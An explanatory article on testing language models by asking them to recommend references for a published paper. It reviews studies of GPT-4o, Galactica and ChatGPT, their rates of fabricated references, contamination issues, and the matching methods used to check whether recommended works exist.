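# Recommending references for a paper as a test of language models' scholarly knowledge

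## What the test asks of a model and where it came from

Reference recommendation tests how much of the scholarly literature a language model has retained. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. The tester gives the model a published paper's title, authors, year, venue and abstract and asks for relevant references. The tester then looks up each answer in a catalogue of the literature and compares it with the paper's own reference list. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, using 10,000 papers.

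Suppose the focal paper is *Content-Based Citation Recommendation* (2018), by Bhagavatula, Power and colleagues, which describes software that suggests citations for a draft. The references at its end are the true reference list. A model might suggest a 2014 paper by Ren and colleagues on ClusCite, an older program for the same job, which Bhagavatula and colleagues do cite. It might also suggest *Citation Recommendation* (2020), by Färber and Jatowt, a survey of the field. The survey is real and clearly relevant, but it came out two years after the focal paper, so it cannot be on the list. Finally, the model might invent a paper, giving it a sensible title about neural ranking of citations, two believable surnames and a well-known conference.

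Each reference the model recommends is either real or fabricated, and either on the paper's true reference list or not. Each combination suggests something different about the model.

A real reference on the list, such as the ClusCite paper, is the best possible result, but it could have several explanations. The model may have learned enough about the field to choose what a specialist would. It may have been trained on the focal paper and be reproducing its bibliography. Or the work may be so widely cited that it is a safe guess for almost any paper in the area.

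A model that recommends a real work missing from the focal paper's reference list shows that it can reproduce the details of an existing work. We can't tell from the list whether that work belongs in the paper. As Färber and Jatowt point out, authors leave out good papers because of page limits or because they had no access to them.

A fabricated reference off the list suggests that the model has learned what references in the field look like without producing one that exists.

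A paper's reference list should contain no fabricated references, since authors are supposed to cite works that exist. If a scoring program flags a reference on the list as fabricated, the first thing to check is the lookup. The database may lack the work, or the model may have garbled the title so that it matches the list but not the database. The reference could also be fabricated in the paper itself, since *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that a small share of published papers now contain fabricated references.

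### What the scores measure

The model gets no search engine and no documents, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training has stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff. *GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of citations from language models, found that 27.61% of the generated references dated 2000 were fabricated, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The cutoff is probably not the only reason for the difference, since other authors have also had less time to mention recent papers.

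The tester counts a reference as real if it matches a record in a bibliographic database, a catalogue that lists titles, authors, dates and often which paper cites which. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar cover many subjects, and PubMed covers medicine and the life sciences.

If a paper cites 40 works and a model recommends 20 references, of which 12 exist and 5 are on the paper's list, the existence rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of the recommendations that are on the list, which is 5 out of 20, or 25%. Recall is the share of the list that the model recommended, which is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. A model can raise precision by recommending only a few works that are likely to be on the list, and recall by recommending hundreds, so neither number means much without the other. The two are equal if the model recommends exactly as many references as the list holds, which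 is the number that Algaba and colleagues request.

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used references to study the false statements that researchers call hallucinations, and compared them to the fruit fly, a convenient organism for studying wider problems in biology. It is hard to establish whether a historical claim appeared in a model's training text, because the claim can be worded in many ways. A paper's title has one fixed wording that is usually too specific to turn up on the web by accident, and publishers want people to find it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore searched the web for each exact title and called the reference fabricated if nothing came back. They had four computer scientists label 100 of the references by hand, and the search agreed with each of them on at least 99.

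The test has plenty of material, since more than 17.5 million papers met the conditions Algaba and colleagues set for their sample. Each paper's reference list, which its authors compiled for their own purposes, serves as the answer key, so nobody has to pay experts to write questions and answers.

Using a paper's own reference list as the answer key has a weakness that is older than chatbots. Färber and Jatowt call this style of scoring "citation re-prediction", because a system gets credit for repeating what authors did. Authors cite themselves, their colleagues and whatever is already prominent, so a system with better judgement than theirs would lose marks.

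### From ranking papers to generating them

Before language models were used for citation recommendation, systems chose papers from a fixed collection. Bhagavatula and colleagues built one that converted the title and abstract of each paper in its collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. Given a draft, the system took the nearest papers as candidates and added the works they cite. A second neural network then estimated the probability that the draft would cite each candidate, and the system recommended the candidates with the highest estimates.

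Bhagavatula and colleagues scored the top 20 recommendations with F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. Their best results were 0.329 on a collection of about 45,000 medical papers, 0.303 on about 50,000 computer science papers, and 0.126 on nearly 7 million papers. The last score is low partly because papers in that collection cite 8.4 others on average, so 20 recommendations can rarely all be right. Still, purpose-built software scored this low even when choosing from a closed list of real papers, so a chatbot's low recall may not reveal much about its scholarly knowledge.

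Software that chooses references from a list of real papers can recommend an irrelevant paper, but it cannot invent one. A language model has no such list and writes out each title piece by piece, so it can also recommend papers that don't exist.

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) is an early and thorough account of how well that can work. Galactica was a language model from Meta AI trained mostly on scientific text, including 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes. The developers replaced each citation in that text with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, placed between special markers. A user could then end a sentence with the opening marker, and the model would fill in a reference. The developers also tried alphanumeric codes in place of titles. Titles gave higher accuracy, but smaller models invented more works with them.

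The test used three datasets. The first paired 644 machine learning methods and datasets with the papers that introduced them, so a model given a sentence about using ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network, should cite the ResNet paper. The second paired 110 concepts from other sciences with their original papers. The third, which was the hardest for the larger models, held 1,869 passages from papers kept out of the training data, each cut off just before a citation. The models were compared with two search systems, one that matched keywords and one that compared embeddings. The embedding system was tested both as released and after extra training on 10 million passages paired with the papers they cite.

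| System | Machine learning concepts | Other concepts | Passages from papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
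| Embedding search, as released | 16.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Embedding search, extra training | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

Accuracy rose with every increase in model size, and on passages from papers the largest model was right more than four times as often as the best search system. This is good evidence that a model's parameters can store usable knowledge of which papers cite which. The comparison probably overstates Galactica's advantage somewhat, because the search systems returned their nearest matches without a second ranking step like the one Bhagavatula and colleagues had used. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish wrong answers that name a real paper from those that name an invented one.

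Taylor and colleagues also checked whether the model favoured popular papers. They counted how often each predicted reference appeared in their corpus and compared the distribution of those counts with the distribution for the correct references. The small versions favoured popular papers, and the bias shrank as the model grew.

### ChatGPT's invented references

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users soon noticed that it cited works they could not find. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) counted such citations. In April 2023 they asked the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT for short papers, each with at least five scholarly sources, on 42 topics that first-year students might write about, such as the purpose of Stonehenge or the effects of Brexit. They then searched for all 636 references in Google Scholar,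 PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' sites. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match on both title and authors, and treated a wrong journal or year as an error in a real reference.

Under that fairly generous rule, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. For journal articles alone, the figures were 73% and 18%. The rate for book chapters was 70% for both versions, though only 33 of the references were book chapters. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in a date, volume or page number.

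The fabricated articles were hard to spot. The models attributed 98% of them to real journals, and every reference, real or fabricated, was at least broadly relevant to its topic.

These numbers are from 2023, and even then they depended heavily on what researchers asked. The six earlier studies that Walters and Wilder collected had found fabrication rates from 17% to 94%, the highest based on just 18 references. In July 2026, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reported that 7.13% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. The topics, prompts and browsing conditions differ too much to treat the change from 55% to 7% as a trend.

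### Two neighbouring tasks

When a model writes a student essay, researchers can check whether its sources exist and whether the details are right, but they can't measure recall because there is no fixed set of works the essay should have cited. The model is also free to favor parts of the topic where it can easily reproduce the relevant works. Starting from a focal paper removes much of that freedom and provides a reference list for measuring recall.

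The other related task is naming the one paper that a particular sentence cites. Specialists call this local citation recommendation, and they call recommending references for a whole manuscript global citation recommendation. *Citation Recommendation using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) explains that the global task often has many correct answers, while the local one typically has only one.

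*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) is a strict version of the local task, built from 130 excerpts, mostly from recent machine learning papers, that each point to one identifiable work. Human experts given at most two minutes per excerpt found the right paper 69.7% of the time. Language models without search scored between 4.2% and 18.5%, and a GPT-4o system that could search for and read papers scored 35.3%.

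The low scores without search are not a measure of parametric knowledge, because CiteME contains only excerpts that GPT-4o could not answer from memory. To make the benchmark hard, Press and colleagues tested GPT-4o on every excerpt without internet access and removed the 124 it could answer, nearly half of the original set, which left 130.

Later work on the local task has concentrated on better searching. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a system that can search inside the text of papers and reached 68.1% on the same excerpts, about the same as the human score. Their expert annotators also judged some of the system's alternative suggestions to be at least as good evidence as the original citation, so a task that expects one answer sometimes has several acceptable ones. By September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCite*, described fabrication as largely solved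 for systems that search a database. They see the open problem as citations to real papers that don't support the claims they accompany.

A system that searches is therefore better for anyone who only wants good references. Withholding search makes sense for studying what the model remembers, as Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) set out to do in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, the forerunner of the GPT-4o experiment. They gave GPT-4 the opening parts of 166 machine learning papers with the citations blanked out and asked it to fill them in. All 166 had appeared online after GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists.

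The later experiment used an abstract instead of the introduction. Algaba and colleagues argue that this reduces the reliance on memorisation and is closer to how researchers would ask such a question. But GPT-4o could still rely on memorisation, because the focal papers date from 1999 to 2021, early enough for it to have trained on many of them, and a title with its authors' names is a very strong cue for recalling a particular paper.

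## The prompt, the sample of papers and the number of references requested

For the GPT-4o experiment, Algaba and colleagues took their focal papers from SciSciNet, an open database that links research papers to their authors, journals, citations and funding. They picked 10,000 at random from the 17.5 million eligible papers, about 13% of the 133.5 million in the database.

### The sample

A focal paper had to come from a journal ranked in the top quarter of its subject, date from 1999 to 2021, have 3 to 54 references and have been cited at least once. It also needed a main field, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a document) and an abstract. The researchers fetched the abstracts from Crossref and Semantic Scholar.

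Some of these rules are practical, because a paper without an abstract leaves little to put in the prompt and a list of one or two references gives too little to score. The upper limit of 54 references excludes long review articles, which can cite hundreds of works. The average focal paper in the sample cites about 27.

The rule about journals probably matters more. Papers in leading journals, and the works they cite, are likely to appear more often in training text than other work, so this sample may be easier for a model than a random sample of scientific papers. The rule also excludes conference papers, which make up much of the computer science literature.

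SciSciNet sorts papers into 19 broad fields. Medicine, biology and chemistry make up the largest shares of the sample, much as they do in the database, while philosophy has only 15 of the 10,000 papers. An overall score therefore mostly reflects performance in the natural and medical sciences. To check whether these unequal numbers caused the differences between fields, Algaba and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 papers from each field and compared those. The differences remained, but the philosophy results still rest on only 15 papers.

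### What GPT-4o received

The researchers used a fixed version of GPT-4o from August 2024. They put the question in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, and sent the paper's details as the user's message. Here are the two parts together, filled in for an invented paper that cites 31 works, with the opening sentence reworded:

> The details of a published article are below. Can you provide 31 references that would be relevant to this paper?
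>
> Title: Street lighting and the foraging range of hedgehogs in a northern European city
>
> Authors: Marta Lindqvist, Owen Achterberg
>
> Year: 2013
>
> Venue: Biological Conservation
>
> Abstract: Artificial light changes the night-time behaviour of many mammals, but few studies have looked at hedgehogs. We fitted 24 hedgehogs with radio tags in streets with and without lighting and recorded their positions over two summers. Animals in lit streets foraged over smaller areas and crossed fewer roads. We discuss the results in relation to food supply and predation by badgers.

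An abstract summarizes a paper's subject in a few sentences, and abstracts look much the same in every field, so the same prompt works for philosophy and chemistry.

The other fields are clues too. A model that has trained on a lot of text from *Biological Conservation* could name the journal's best-known papers on urban mammals without relying much on the abstract. The authors' names could lead it to their earlier papers, which they are quite likely to cite. GPT-4o probably made little use of the names, since its lists contained fewer self-citations than the authors' own lists.

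Algaba and colleagues report no run with a field left out of the prompt, so we can't tell how much each field contributed. Running the same papers again without the names, and then without the journal, would show how much those two matter.

The year gives the model a rough idea of how old the references should be, but the prompt doesn't restrict it to earlier work. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, went back to the same data and found that about 6% of the existing papers GPT-4o suggested came out after the focal paper. Adding a sentence to the prompt that ruled out later work would probably have prevented most of these suggestions.

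Algaba and colleagues also didn't tell GPT-4o to name only works it was sure of. They kept the wording simple on purpose, and they note that more sophisticated prompting might reduce fabrication. The results therefore come from one plain prompt and may understate what GPT-4o could do with a better one.

### Asking for as many references as the paper cites

GPT-4o was asked for as many references as the focal paper had. Otherwise it might have listed ten famous papers each time, and comparing those with full bibliographies of 30 or 40 would partly have measured the difference in length.

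Short lists tend to make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Predictable Confabulations* about their own test, in which models named ten references on a topic. If a model can rank works by how strongly it recalls them, its first ten will include too many of the easy, standard ones. A request for 30 also draws in works it recalls less strongly.

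The drawback of a fixed number is that the model has to keep listing references after it runs out of works it can recall. GPT-4o generally did so. The researchers requested 274,951 references and ended up with 274,497, but only about 43% of those matched a database record. Mobini and colleagues found that none of GPT-4o's suggestions matched for 779 of the focal papers. When they gave the same prompts and counts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, it had no matches for 89 papers.

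Other models also tend to supply the full number of references. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models, counting variants, for ten references on each of 24 topics, some of which had fewer than 50 scholarly works. The instructions ruled out any commentary, so a model had no place to explain a short list. Only 207 of the 9,120 requested references were missing, mostly from the smallest models' responses.

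It is harder to establish how much requesting long lists reduced the share of references that existed. Algaba and colleagues found a correlation of −0.10 between the number of references requested for each paper and this share. The correlation is weak, although they call it moderate. If the relationship is linear, the number requested accounts for about 1% of the variation between papers. They conclude that long requests are not the main reason for low existence rates.

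That is reasonable, but the researchers never varied the number of references requested for a single paper. Papers with long reference lists differ from papers with short ones in other ways. In this sample, those with long lists tend to be newer, because reference lists grew over the period. They may also cover heavily studied subjects, where a model has more real works to recall, and this would hide some of the harm done by asking for many references.

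A direct test would be to ask a model for 5, 15 and then 45 references for the same paper. Another is to check whether fabricated references are more common towards the end of each list. *Data for How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature* (2025), a public release of 7.5 gigabytes, may let other researchers check this without querying a model again.

Even when GPT-4o is asked for as many references as the paper contains, its list ends up shorter than the paper's once unmatched references are removed. Its average list falls from about 27 works to about 12. For one comparison of citation counts, Algaba and colleagues therefore cut each true reference list to the length of GPT-4o's remaining list, keeping the most cited works.

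Some researchers let the model stop early instead. *Idea2Prior* (2026) describes a system for finding papers related to a research idea. Its prompt sets a maximum number of papers, tells the model to list only papers it reasonably believes exist, and lets it leave an uncertain year or venue blank. This should reduce padding, but it produces lists of different lengths, which are harder to compare. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses topic-only prompts that limit the model to papers it is confident exist but ask for at least eight. A model may be unable to meet both requirements on a narrow topic.

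Requesting exactly as many references as a paper cites is artificial, because someone looking for references for a half-written draft doesn't know how many the finished paper will cite.

### From free text to a table

Algaba and colleagues let GPT-4o write its references in any format, because earlier research had found that strict formatting rules can make models worse at some tasks. They then had a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, put each reference's authors, number of authors, title, year and venue into a table. This let them search SciSciNet for each title and compare the authors.

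This step can add its own errors. If GPT-4o mini drops a reference or tidies a garbled title, the table no longer matches what GPT-4o wrote. Few references can have disappeared, since the final total was only 454 below the number requested, but the total doesn't show whether any titles were altered.

The same group had used GPT-4 for this job in their earlier experiment. They checked its output by hand and found occasional errors, such as an extra final row containing only dots. They could also compare the extracted titles with Semantic Scholar's records, but only for real references, because titles invented by a model have no record there.

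### The earlier experiment, with a gap for every citation

Algaba and colleagues gave the model much more to read in the earlier experiment, which they first ran in November 2023. They collected machine learning papers that were accepted at one of four leading conferences (AAAI, NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR) and first appeared on the preprint server arXiv between March 2022 and October 2023. They downloaded each paper's source files, deleted everything except the authors, conference, abstract, introduction and references, and replaced every citation with a number in square brackets. They then removed the reference list and kept it as the answer key. They excluded papers whose files were incomplete or would not compile, which left 166 papers and 3,066 references.

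The model had to suggest one reference for each numbered citation. Suppose the introduction to the hedgehog paper said that hedgehogs avoid places where badgers are common, and cited [7]. The model would have to name reference 7. A paper on hedgehog diet would be wrong, even if the authors cite it two paragraphs later. In the GPT-4o experiment, that suggestion would count as correct because it could match anything on the paper's reference list.

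Some brackets hold a range, such as [4–8], so the suggestions for them cannot be matched to individual works. The researchers therefore reported separate figures for citations that stand alone.

If the prompt is a paper's introduction with the references removed, the model can see what each citation is for. The text may also name the method or dataset that a missing reference introduced, which makes some references easy to identify. If the prompt contains only the abstract, the model also has to work out which parts of the literature the paper would draw on, but the scoring is cruder.

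Here too, the number of gaps determined the number of answers. In a second round, the researchers told GPT-4 which of its references did not exist and asked for replacements. The share of references that matched a database record rose from about 64% to about 87%, but the share that appeared in the focal paper rose only from about 17% to 20%. So GPT-4 could often produce a real work on the second attempt, but usually not one that the focal paper cited.

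The researchers ran the first round five times with GPT-4. Any two runs shared on average only 17% of their references, but the proportion of references that existed stayed between 63% and 68%. The GPT-4o experiment has only one list per focal paper. With 10,000 papers, its averages should be steady, but if GPT-4o varies anywhere near as much as GPT-4 did, one list is poor evidence of what it could recall about a given paper.

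### When the focal paper is in the training data

Contamination means that test material is also in the model's training data. Here it could let a model reproduce a focal paper's reference list without being able to identify relevant works. This can happen even if the model was not trained on the full paper, because publishers and databases often show reference lists on open web pages when the article itself is behind a paywall.

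The GPT-4o experiment has no focal papers from after the model's knowledge cutoff to compare with the older ones. Algaba and colleagues cite the low overlap as evidence against recitation, since fewer than 9% of GPT-4o's real suggestions were on the focal paper's own list. This rules out wholesale copying but not partial recall. A model that had memorized three references from a list of 30 and guessed the rest could score the same as a model whose training data covered the field but not the paper.

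The earlier experiment avoided this problem by testing GPT-4 on papers newer than its training data. In July 2024, Algaba and colleagues repeated the first round with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data did include the papers. Where a citation stood alone, GPT-4 had named the right work about 13% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o and 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of suggestions that appeared anywhere in the focal paper rose more, from 17% for GPT-4 to 33% for GPT-4o and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

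Contamination and better models would each produce a rise like this, and the experiment can't separate them because the newer models were both more capable and more exposed. Running GPT-4 on similar conference papers from 2019 and 2020, which it could have trained on, would have shown the effect of exposure with the model held constant.

Using papers from after the cutoff creates a different problem. A machine learning paper from October 2023 cites many papers from 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4's training data contained little or none of that work. Each of those references counts as a miss, so the score partly reflects when training stopped.

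A cleaner test therefore needs focal papers published after the cutoff and references published before it. Few recent papers cite only old work, so the practical solution is to score just the pre-cutoff references on each list and ask the model for that number. These references have had longer to become well known, which makes the task easier, and the test doesn't measure knowledge of recent literature.

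Leaving out the authors' names would also help. Research groups reuse references from one paper to the next, so a model that has memorized a group's 2023 bibliography already has part of the answer for the group's 2025 paper.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, come closer to this than either of the earlier experiments. They tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 1,746 papers from the 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences. All the papers appeared after the models' training cutoffs. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and gave the model the sentences on either side, the section heading, the number of works cited, and the paper's title, venue and year, but not its authors' names. Removing the sentences left 63,944 gaps covering 132,913 citations.

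Liu and colleagues' main analysis included references too recent for the models to know. In sentences that contrasted a paper with earlier work, the models cited publications 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those the human authors cited. The cutoff could have caused this difference, but the models still cited older publications when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only works old enough for each model to have known.

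Later models will have trained on the 2025 papers, so each generation of models has to be tested on a new set of focal papers. A change in scores between generations may then be partly due to the change of papers.

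## Checking whether a recommended reference exists

After GPT-4o mini had put the references into a table, Algaba and colleagues used fuzzy matching to check which of them were real. Fuzzy matching compares text by similarity and tolerates small differences. Requiring exact titles would have rejected too many real references, because a model might drop a subtitle or write "behavior" where the journal printed "behaviour". The existence rate depends partly on how much difference the researchers choose to tolerate.

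### How the program finds a match

SciSciNet's 133.5 million records are too many to compare with each reference letter by letter. The program therefore sends each title to Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, and gets back the three records whose titles fit best. Elasticsearch ranks them with a formula called BM25. In its standard form, the score of a title T for a query Q is:

score(T, Q) = Σ IDF(w) × f(w, T) × (k + 1) / (f(w, T) + k × (1 − b + b × |T| / L))

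The sum runs over the words w in the query. f(w, T) is the number of times w occurs in title T, |T| is its length in words, L is the average title length in words, and k and b are constants (1.2 and 0.75 by default in Elasticsearch). IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of titles in the collection and n is the number that contain w.

Rare words therefore have the most weight. If 2,000 titles in SciSciNet contain "hedgehogs" and 5 million contain "effects", "hedgehogs" has a weight of about 11.1 and "effects" about 3.3. A second occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the first, and each matching word adds less in a long title, which is more likely to share words by chance. A misspelt word adds nothing, but the other words will usually be enough to find the right record.

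The program then compares the reference with each of the three candidates using the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one piece of text into another. Turning "Diet of urban hedgehogs" into "Diets of urban hedgehog" takes two edits, adding an "s" to "Diet" and removing the "s" from "hedgehogs". A common way to convert the distance into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. Both titles have 23 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/23, or 0.91.

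For titles, Algaba and colleagues used a partial version of this comparison, which allows for truncated or rearranged text, so a title without its subtitle can still score very high. The program compares authors by the names that the two lists share, allowing for missing names and differences in order.

Each candidate has a title score and an author score. The program averages the two, keeps the candidate with the highest average, and accepts it if the title score is above 0.90 and the author score is above 0.50. The match doesn't depend on the year or journal.

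The author threshold is lenient but necessary, because an invented title such as "Urban hedgehogs" could appear within a longer real one, and only the author names would then show that the reference is wrong.

The program can also wrongly reject a reference because it chooses a candidate before applying the thresholds. Suppose one candidate scores 0.85 on title and 1.00 on authors, and another scores 0.95 and 0.80. The first has the higher average, so the program picks it and then rejects it for its title, although the second would have passed. This is probably rare, since it requires two papers with similar titles and overlapping authors.

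### The existence rate and its correction

The program matched 116,939 of the 274,497 references, an existence rate of 42.6%. The measured fabrication rate is the remaining 57.4%.

Algaba and colleagues looked up a random sample of 100 references in Google Scholar by hand to see how often the program was wrong. The program had accepted 42 of these, and all 42 were real. It had rejected the other 58, but 5 of them existed.

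If the same share of all rejected references exist, the corrected existence rate is 0.426 + 0.574 × 5/58, or about 47.5%, and the program missed about 13,600 real references.

Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 58 (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 3.7% to 18.6%, which puts the corrected existence rate between about 45% and 53%. Some accepted references may also be wrong. A 7% error rate among them would lower the estimate by three points, yet a sample of 42 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. So GPT-4o invented roughly half of its references, but the check is too small to show whether the true figure is above or below half. Looking up 1,000 rejected references would narrow their share of the uncertainty to about one point either way.

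*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a similar error rate for its own matching program, which had rejected 8 real references in a sample of 75. However, that check relied on GPT-4.1-mini with web search, and language models can be poor judges of whether a reference exists. *CiteAudit* (2026) introduced a benchmark that combines citation errors found in real papers with artificial ones. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine references in the part drawn from real papers, but none of 3,586 in the artificial part. CiteAudit's own system, which compares each reference with web pages and database records, wrongly flagged 100 of the 2,889.

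### A stricter rule

OpenJudge's *Reference Hallucination Arena*, a public benchmark in which models recommend papers on a topic, checks references without similarity thresholds. The title must have the same words in the same order as the real one, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Every author surname the model gives must appear on the paper, and the year must be the same. The program searches Crossref, PubMed, arXiv and DBLP (a computer science bibliography), and a full match in any one of them is enough.

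Suppose a model recommends *Content-Based Citation Recommendation*, the 2018 paper from the first example, with the right title and authors but the year 2016. The GPT-4o program would accept the reference if SciSciNet has the paper, because the program doesn't check the year. OpenJudge's program would find the paper but count the reference as not found because the years differ, though it also records which fields matched.

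*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* falls between the two. It gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counts a reference as confirmed at 80 or more. The reference with the wrong year would just pass, as would one with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors.

| Rule | Right title and authors, wrong year | Right title and year, wrong authors |
|---|---|---|
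| Algaba and colleagues | Accepted | Normally rejected |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Accepted with 80 points | Accepted with 80 points |
| OpenJudge | Rejected | Rejected |

The audit calls matches in the middle band of the points system, from 65 to 79, "probable". Its main results count only confirmed matches as real, but 71 of the 75 probable matches in its validation sample were genuine. Its fabrication rates are therefore too high, by an amount that depends on how many references fall in this band.

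An exact rule is easy to reproduce, and hardly anything invented will pass it. But it can't tell a made-up paper from a real one with a slip in the date. OpenJudge describes a score below 40% as a sign that the model frequently fabricates references, and a model could score that low while naming mostly real papers. (The documentation also shows a ranking led by a "Model A" with 78.4%. This is a sample of the program's output and not a result for any real model.)

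### Real papers with wrong details

A reference with the wrong year is a different failure from a reference to an invented paper, because a reader can usually still find the paper. There is good evidence that such errors are common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, measured them for 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. BibTeX is a text format that stores each part of a reference in its own field, so the parts are easy to check separately.

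GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash received each paper's title and first author (both authors if there were two) and had to write its BibTeX entry. All three models could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the entries, so the scores below measure how they perform with search, not the knowledge stored in their weights.

| Correct (%) | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
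| Type of publication | 90.3 | 86.1 | 96.9 |
| Author | 93.5 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| Year | 87.4 | 83.1 | 94.4 |
| Journal or conference | 84.8 | 83.4 | 94.7 |
| Volume | 74.8 | 82.4 | 92.6 |
| Title | 78.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Pages | 75.0 | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| DOI | 75.2 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Issue number | 65.6 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| All fields together | 81.4 | 80.4 | 88.9 |
| Entries with every field correct | 46.1 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

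Only about half of the entries were right in every field, even though the models had a specific paper to find and could search for it. Most of the errors were small. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% contained invented information. Among the entries with an error, 65% had only one or two bad fields, and 1% had at least three fields copied from a different source.

The errors in the titles look odd, since the prompt included the title. Most were minor formatting differences that would count as matches under a looser comparison.

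The author scores make the models look more accurate than they are, because only the first author's surname had to be right. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to be right, accuracy fell from about 91% to 80%. A third of the entries that failed this stricter test left out co-authors or shortened the list.

Without search, models get co-authors wrong much more often. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, gave models passages from biomedical papers with one reference removed and asked them to supply it. They counted an answer as verifiable if it named a real paper and gave a PubMed number or DOI that led to it. Among 7,581 verifiable answers, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year. Of those that named individual authors, only 51.7% had a correct author list. In the others, the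 model typically got the first author right and invented the rest.

Checking every field can separate models that score about the same when only existence is checked. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references in 77.6% and 76.6% of their responses, but every field was correct in 54.6% for Opus and only 19.9% for Sonnet. Topaz and colleagues also found answers that pair a real title with another paper's identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

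Researchers disagree about how to classify a reference with a real title and invented authors. Topaz and colleagues count it as a real paper with an error. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, count it as a hallucinated reference, and 17 of the 30 they found in published computing education papers were of this kind. The GPT-4o program would reject it if too few of the names matched. Some of the 57.4% may therefore be real papers that GPT-4o attributed to the wrong people. The hand check can't show how many, because it compared authors as well as titles.

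Wrong details are also easier to repair than invented papers. When Rao and Callison-Burch looked up each paper's record and had the models revise their entries against it, the share of entries with every field correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. This method works only if a database has the paper's record.

### Works missing from the database

If a model recommends a real work that the database lacks, the program counts it as fabricated. This error is more likely for some kinds of work than for others.

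- Books appear in several editions with different years, and a catalogue may list a book without its chapters.
- Non-English works may be in the database under their original title while the model gives a translation, or the reverse. Authors' names can also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet.
- Recent preprints may not be in the database yet, and authors sometimes change the title before publication.

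SciSciNet takes its records from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft retired at the end of 2021, so it has little or nothing from later years. The focal papers also stop in 2021, but GPT-4o sometimes suggested works newer than the focal paper, and a real paper from 2022 would have had almost no chance of matching a SciSciNet record.

Missing books are unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's rejected references. The humanities and social sciences rely heavily on books, yet Algaba and colleagues found higher existence rates in those fields than in the natural sciences. Books also made up a larger share of the matched references than of the true reference lists.

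A database can cover one subject well and miss most papers in another. While building their answer key, Rao and Callison-Burch searched DBLP for papers they already knew and found 216 of 247 in artificial intelligence but only 22 of 250 in quantum computing. PubMed had a match for 148 of 250 medical papers. Later, when GPT-5 and Claude looked up papers through a service that draws on several databases, 14.7% of lookups for papers from 2025 and 2026 failed, compared with 10.6% for well-known older ones. Some of those failures may be due to bad queries, since the models chose what to search for.

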